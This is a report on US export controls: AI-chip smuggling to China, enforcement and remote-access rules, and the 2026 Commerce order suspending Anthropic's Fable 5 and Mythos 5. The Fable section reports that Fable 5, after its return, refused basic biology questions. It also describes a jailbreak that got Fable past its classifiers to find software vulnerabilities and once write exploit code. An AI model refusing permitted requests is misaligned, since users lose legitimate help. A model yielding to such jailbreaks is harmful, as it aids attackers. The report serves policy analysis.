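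### Who needs a licence

Export licensing rules continue to apply as AI chips move through the supply chain. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, sells them to companies such as Super Micro, which build them into servers, usually eight to a machine. The servers then go to data centres, directly or through distributors. Depending on the destination and what a company knows about the final user, it may need a licence to export the servers, ship them from one foreign country to another, or hand them over within a foreign country.

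Until November 2026, exporters could send these servers to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence but needed one to send them on to China, so paperwork naming a customer in Kuala Lumpur looked legal. A sale inside the United States isn't an export. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* traced two US buyers to Chinese-owned groups and reported that some companies of this kind had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

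Breaches are often discovered when two records don't match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, and the gap doesn't prove where the missing chips went. The US Justice Department is investigating.

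Researchers have also found evidence in finished models of which chips were used to train them. Training starts from random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. The research group Unemployment Labs recovered traces of these patterns from published weights. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the traces in six models from four Chinese companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters may not send to China. The method correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But it requires a copy of the weights, and it identifies the type of chip, not its location, so a developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would leave the same traces as one that smuggled them into China.

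### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, estimates that chips smuggled through 2025 had the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate chip smuggling to China. The first starts with court cases and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For example, if half of the alleged amount, 150,000, really reached China and investigators notice a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. The total would be about 190,000 if they notice 80%, and 1.5 million if they notice only 10%. Epoch AI's model is more elaborate, but most of the range in its estimate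 comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that investigators notice. Nobody has measured that share for chips, so Epoch AI based its central guess of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It gives a median estimate of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. Dealers are fairly visible because they need customers and selling these chips is legal inside China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, with a claimed stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

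CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is close, but it borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the two estimates are not fully independent. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware reaching China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 million chips if all of them were B200s, a Blackwell model.

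Nvidia disputes that chip smuggling is significant. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at less than half of one percent "in recent court cases" and mentioned tens of millions of chips in service worldwide. The largest case involves about 80,000 chips, which is 0.4% of 20 million, so Nvidia may well be right about the court cases, but these exclude smuggling that nobody has caught. The spokesperson also called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which the publicly alleged cases alone would equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself.

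### Prosecutions and penalties

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a common pattern in American prosecutions: companies that looked legitimate, a stop in Southeast Asia and new labels on the goods. These are some of the main cases, and most of the allegations remain unproven:

| Case | Hardware involved | Status in early December 2026 |
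|---|---|---|
| Three people linked to Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Charged in March 2026; one has pleaded guilty |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested in October 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Nine people in Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Indicted in August 2026 |

The Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed most of them on to China. It traces $510 million worth of servers to China. According to the indictment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, one defendant helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce officer's inspection in place of the real ones, which had already gone. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

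In the Earthmade case, prosecutors had bank records and emails. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that a packing list showed the servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but that an alleged co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

After that arrest, Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, but the fines alone don't support that claim. Epoch AI lists one reported dealer whose chips cost about $50 million and resold for $103 million, a gain of $53 million before expenses. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the main statute behind these controls, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. If that value is the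 $50 million purchase price, the maximum fine is $100 million, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 53% to satisfy p × S > G. If BIS used the resale price instead, the chance would still have to exceed about 26%. Epoch AI's central guess for the chance of detection is 25%, and not every detected scheme ends in a fine.

The risk of prison gives anyone in the United States a reason to comply. The owner of Earthmade, for example, could face more than 20 years. That risk matters much less to a dealer in Shenzhen, because American police cannot make an arrest there.

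Established companies have more to lose from breaking export controls than shell companies, which can dissolve before paying a penalty. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Prosecutors could expect to collect because Cadence has assets, customers and executives within reach of American courts.

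### The bureau's resources

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover all of its licensing and enforcement, not just its work on AI chips. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth 13 times that amount. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, and *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts its small funding with the trade it polices.

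Congress is considering one bill that would let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time and another that would extend the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. The sponsors say smuggling cases often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute.

A third bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a person whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. On a fine the size of the Cadence payment, the reward would be $14 million to $42 million. California's law on frontier developers protects employees who report violations but offers them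 no reward. Large rewards could raise the chance of detection more than 25 new specialists would, although an informant who exposes a bankrupt shell company would get very little.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check where advanced chips are. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that chips had reached prohibited users. This would be third-party reporting, because the chipmaker would report on its customer.

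One way to check a chip's location uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which answers with a digital signature that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must come from a chip at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a server there in less than 25 milliseconds. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer. A slow network can cause an honest owner to fail the check, so a failure would call for an inspection before any penalty.

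Nvidia long played down the need for such a system. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. But the company developed location software, and at the end of November 2026 it said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By then Congress was investigating Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. A requirement in Nvidia's own contracts can start sooner than a legal one, but Nvidia chooses which customers to cover and can drop the requirement when political pressure eases.

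The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The three measures survived House-Senate negotiations, when an administration usually lobbies for final changes, but they are not yet law. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip bill removed from that year's defence bill.

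### Renting chips abroad

A location check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet while every chip stays at the location listed in its export papers. In April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Financial Express, one installation of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would cost more than $2.5 billion, as much as all the servers in the Super Micro case.

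Sales of computing time were permitted because BIS had long said that they are not exports, since the provider ships nothing to its customer. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by giving BIS power over remote use as well as shipments. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate has not. The act is not one of the three bills in the defence package, though the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

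The administration then acted without a new statute. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units (989 × 16), so The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier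 model in a reasonable time.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that under the rule, suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships. This is a sensible way to handle a firm that withholds information, because the firm does not get the chips if it stays silent. The American compute survey gave BIS no similar way to put pressure on a developer it had overlooked.

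The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except where the recipient is an American company and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Data centres that already serve the restricted customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give inspectors two more records to compare.

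But the rule's legal basis is doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A data centre operator that challenges the rule could cite the pending bill and the bureau's earlier guidance. The licence for the initial shipment is probably the rule's strongest part, since that is an ordinary export. Its weakest part is the claim that an operator needs permission when chips it already owns start serving a different customer.

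### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify every foreign customer and the people who ultimately owned it, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Each provider would have had to certify its procedures to Commerce every year.

A provider would also have had to tell Commerce, normally within 15 days, when a foreign customer's use of its servers could produce a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. Even if the customer wanted to keep the training run secret, the provider had billing records and would have broken the law by ignoring them.

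Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the cost and to the loss of customers' privacy. A provider would have to collect documents from every customer to determine who was foreign, and would find it hard to know what a customer was training without looking at the customer's work. They also warned that foreign customers would switch to providers outside the United States, which is a strong objection to a rule that applies to only one country's companies. The privacy objection is weaker when a provider only has to determine the size of a training run, since billing records show that, but it is fair when the provider has to determine what the model might do.

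Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The duty to report training runs came from that order. The identity checks were based on an older order from Trump's first term, so Commerce could have kept them, but they did not become a general duty either. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. This is much weaker than the 2024 proposal, because a provider would have little reason to report a customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars unless it feared being blamed later.

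The November 2026 rule revives part of the idea by requiring data centres abroad to know who owns their customers. But it applies to exported chips, so it seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents servers in Virginia. It also does not require anyone to report a training run.

### What a buyer can hide

Smugglers have shown that a buyer can acquire a large cluster without the authorities noticing in time. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges 29 months later, while a large training run takes about three months. Two percent of Epoch AI's central estimate is roughly 13,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks in a single cluster. If a developer with such a cluster filed no report, an investigation as slow as the Super Micro case would reach it long after the model was finished.

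Large public companies could hardly hide a run of 10^26 FLOP from their auditors, staff and suppliers. Their accounts can still be misleading. For example, Nvidia counts a sale to a Chinese-owned company in California as American revenue. The Super Micro case also suggests that a few people inside a public company can hide a great deal for two years, even from the company. Regulators enforcing a compute reporting law can therefore expect fairly honest totals from the best-known developers, but they need informants and cloud records to find the rest.

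Frequent policy changes make compliance a poor investment. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. It announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it 18 months later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied. If a system for checking customers cost $12 million and saved a company $5 million a year in expected penalties, the rule would have to last about two and a half years for the system to pay for itself. The Diffusion Rule had been out for only four months when BIS said it would not enforce it.

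Advance notice of a rule can speed up the conduct it is meant to stop. Chinese AI companies tried to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the remote-access rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). In April 2025, the US government stopped unlicensed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Smugglers then moved more than $1 billion of chips in about three months, the *Financial Times* reported. The government lifted the restriction in July.

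The ban on sending the most advanced chips to China has been more stable, and companies have had four years to build their checks around it. They have the least reason to trust the rules on remote access. For nearly two decades, cloud providers relied on the government's view that renting out computing power was not an export, and BIS now suggests that some of them should report their past arrangements as violations.

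## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which it had until then used on AI chips, to two AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later Commerce ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both, and within hours Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a post by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

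Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have access to Mythos 5.

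### From launch to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. The government learned of their report within days of the launch.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios, quotes a source who said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. In this account, officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and demanded a rollback over an unspecified national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials approved the launch and changed their minds after reading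 Amazon's findings, but they still conflict on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the flaw first.

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, relaying Bloomberg's report on the text, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Press reports say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, which would have ended just before 7 p.m. if the period began when the letter arrived. Anthropic mentions no grace period and says the order took effect immediately.

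Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, whereas an agency that wants a new export rule normally publishes a proposal and takes comments first. BIS has used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China. They avoid the rush of exports that advance notice can cause. But because the letter is confidential and addressed to a single company, other developers can't tell what standard they have to meet.

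### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but the order depended on nationality, so a Canadian student in Ohio needed a licence and an American tourist in Paris did not. Business users were even harder to check because a company that builds Fable into its own software sends all its staff's requests through one account, and some requests come from automated agents.

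Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic exposed. If, hypothetically, 100 million foreign nationals tried to use the model and the check caught 99% of them, a million would still get through. Each could be an unlicensed export, and Lutnick had threatened criminal charges. Switching the models off removed that risk and was easy to verify, since anyone with an account could see that Fable was gone.

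The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, though checking identities on this scale raises other problems.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's abilities, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that these reports rest on anonymous sources.

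Anthropic replied on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

By the end of June, Anthropic had reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and published more detail. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. But every model it tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

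If those tests are right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could get the same help from a Chinese model that no American licence covers. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers reported, not how much more a determined attacker could have extracted with the same technique. Anthropic responds that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and that the jailbreak only got through to requests in this safety margin. Commerce had treated the old safeguards as inadequate, but Anthropic says the department's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

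### Trusted partners first, then everyone

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it did not mention Fable 5.

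The model with fewer safeguards came back first. That sequence makes sense if the worry is who is using the model rather than what it can do, because officials can vet 100 organisations but not the public.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to spot repeated attempts.

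The new classifier burdens honest users by flagging harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passing them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the days after the model's return, describes users' complaints that the restored model also refused basic biology questions.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them test both.
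- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Lutnick's summary of the deal was shorter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity.

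Only the threat of another letter backs these promises. Commerce dropped the licence requirement, so there are no licence terms for Anthropic to violate, and its post names no penalty for falling short. In the deterrence condition p × S > G, S is another worldwide shutdown, a very large sanction for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But p depends on whether officials want to use the power again.

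Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on ease of use, since the technique was little more than a request to fix some code. A shared scale would at least have given the two sides specific criteria to discuss on June 12, although a government should be wary of a scale that developers write themselves.

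### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis is weakest for ordinary customers, whom it affected most. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, Commerce relied on two powers. One, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for that concern. But the order applied equally to customers such as Canadian programmers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce never explained which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

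Commerce also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This section is a better basis for a worldwide restriction because it isn't tied to military intelligence in listed countries. It is still a power over exports, though, so Commerce needed to show that a model is a controlled technology and that letting someone use the model counts as exporting it.

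The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for making a controlled chip clearly qualify. Commerce did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was required. Rozenshtein considers model weights the best fit, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered some of them. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also raises an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument seems weak because the public received Fable's answers, not the software.

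Even if the model is controlled technology, customers might not be receiving it when they use it. When someone abroad sends Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer is sent abroad. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner inside the United States access counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export") only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also taken the position that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. The pending Remote Access Security Act suggests that many in Congress think BIS lacks power over remote use.

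Commerce's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can use that access to distill the model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. With a lot of work, an expert can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is good, but it would be weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than reconstructing source code.

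Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis for the order. If Fable wrote an exploit for a foreign user, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received it. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work. The legal question therefore still depends on the disputed jailbreak. The letter also named the models, not their answers. Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible" on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter's text.

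The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control specifying the technical features that make a model a concern, using a category of the export list reserved for newly controlled items. That would treat all developers alike and help settle whether a model is controlled technology, but a court could still find that using a model over the internet is not an export.

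Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that Commerce had issued the order without a formal interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The American start-up was building Fable into software for drafting and managing court cases, and its developers in Canada had lost access.

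Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also claimed that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the complaint stressed that Anthropic had cut Legion off only because the government threatened to enforce the order. The order was addressed to Anthropic, so Legion had to show that the government had caused its loss.

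Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026), published on July 7. No judge had ruled on whether using a model is an export. BIS claimed power over remote use of chips in its November 2026 rule, so a court may still have to decide a similar question.

The case shows how a government can enforce an order that might not survive a court challenge. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A lawsuit might have taken months, and the company could have faced prosecution if it had ignored the order and then lost in court. Negotiation restored its product in under three weeks. A smaller company with a single product might have had even less choice.

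### The dispute with the Pentagon

Many people doubted the administration's motive for the order because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on February 27 that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and did so on March 3, according to Gulf Times. The designation is meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

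Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the measures and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

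An appeals court in Washington reached a different result on September 25, in a separate case about another procurement law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains why both rulings can stand. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court decided that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, and that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own contracts while Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing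 Bid*).

The June export order looked like punishment because Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and because the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

There is also evidence that the order was not revenge. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and stood to gain from Fable's success. Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with the reported flaw, and the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Lin's ruling concerned the earlier measures, not this order. On the public evidence, a genuine but badly handled security scare seems at least as likely as revenge. Commerce could have made its motive much easier to judge by describing the threat in writing and saying what would end the ban.

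Suspicion of this kind can make later enforcement harder, because the next company to find such a flaw may prefer to tell only the developer. The government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of a product it sold.

Customers abroad concluded that the US government could, without warning, switch off a tool they depended on. A July article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust that the reversal did not repair. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a new model as free of export-control risk. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models, which the Commerce Department cannot switch off.

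## Government review before release, and the bills that would replace it

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order targets models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a stricter approach and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

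### What the order asks of developers

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. The NSA knows a great deal about real cyberattacks, but it rarely has to explain its decisions in public.

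Unlike a compute threshold, this test can catch a small model that is dangerous for its size. But a developer can't tell before training whether its model will be covered.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order doesn't specify when the developer can release the model to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have exclusive access, so descriptions of a 30-day wait before public release are mistaken.

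An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The final order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only its own section, and another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, so the order did not prevent Commerce from using export controls against Anthropic.

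Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. The agency does set the test and the threshold whether or not companies take part, and it could presumably test a model that is already on sale. But the order does not require developers to do anything when their model is designated as covered, so they can ignore the designation without violating the order.

### The unpublished framework

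The agencies finished their framework by the August 1 deadline, and the White House briefed companies three days later. The order had directed officials to design it with AI developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

Outsiders know about the framework from press reports. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models, whose weights are private, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption. The exemption makes practical sense because the government can't recall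 published weights and Chinese laboratories have little reason to volunteer for review. The reported wording may still let officials ask an American developer for an open model before it publishes the weights.

On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed, among other unknowns, whether companies may share their models with foreign governments.

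The administration has since added a separate voluntary accord with six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signers met with the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern how companies supervise their own models, not when they may release them.

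### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, two weeks after the order against Fable 5. It had shown the government the models' capabilities beforehand, and it said the government had requested the limited launch. "Bad news," Altman wrote, explaining that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

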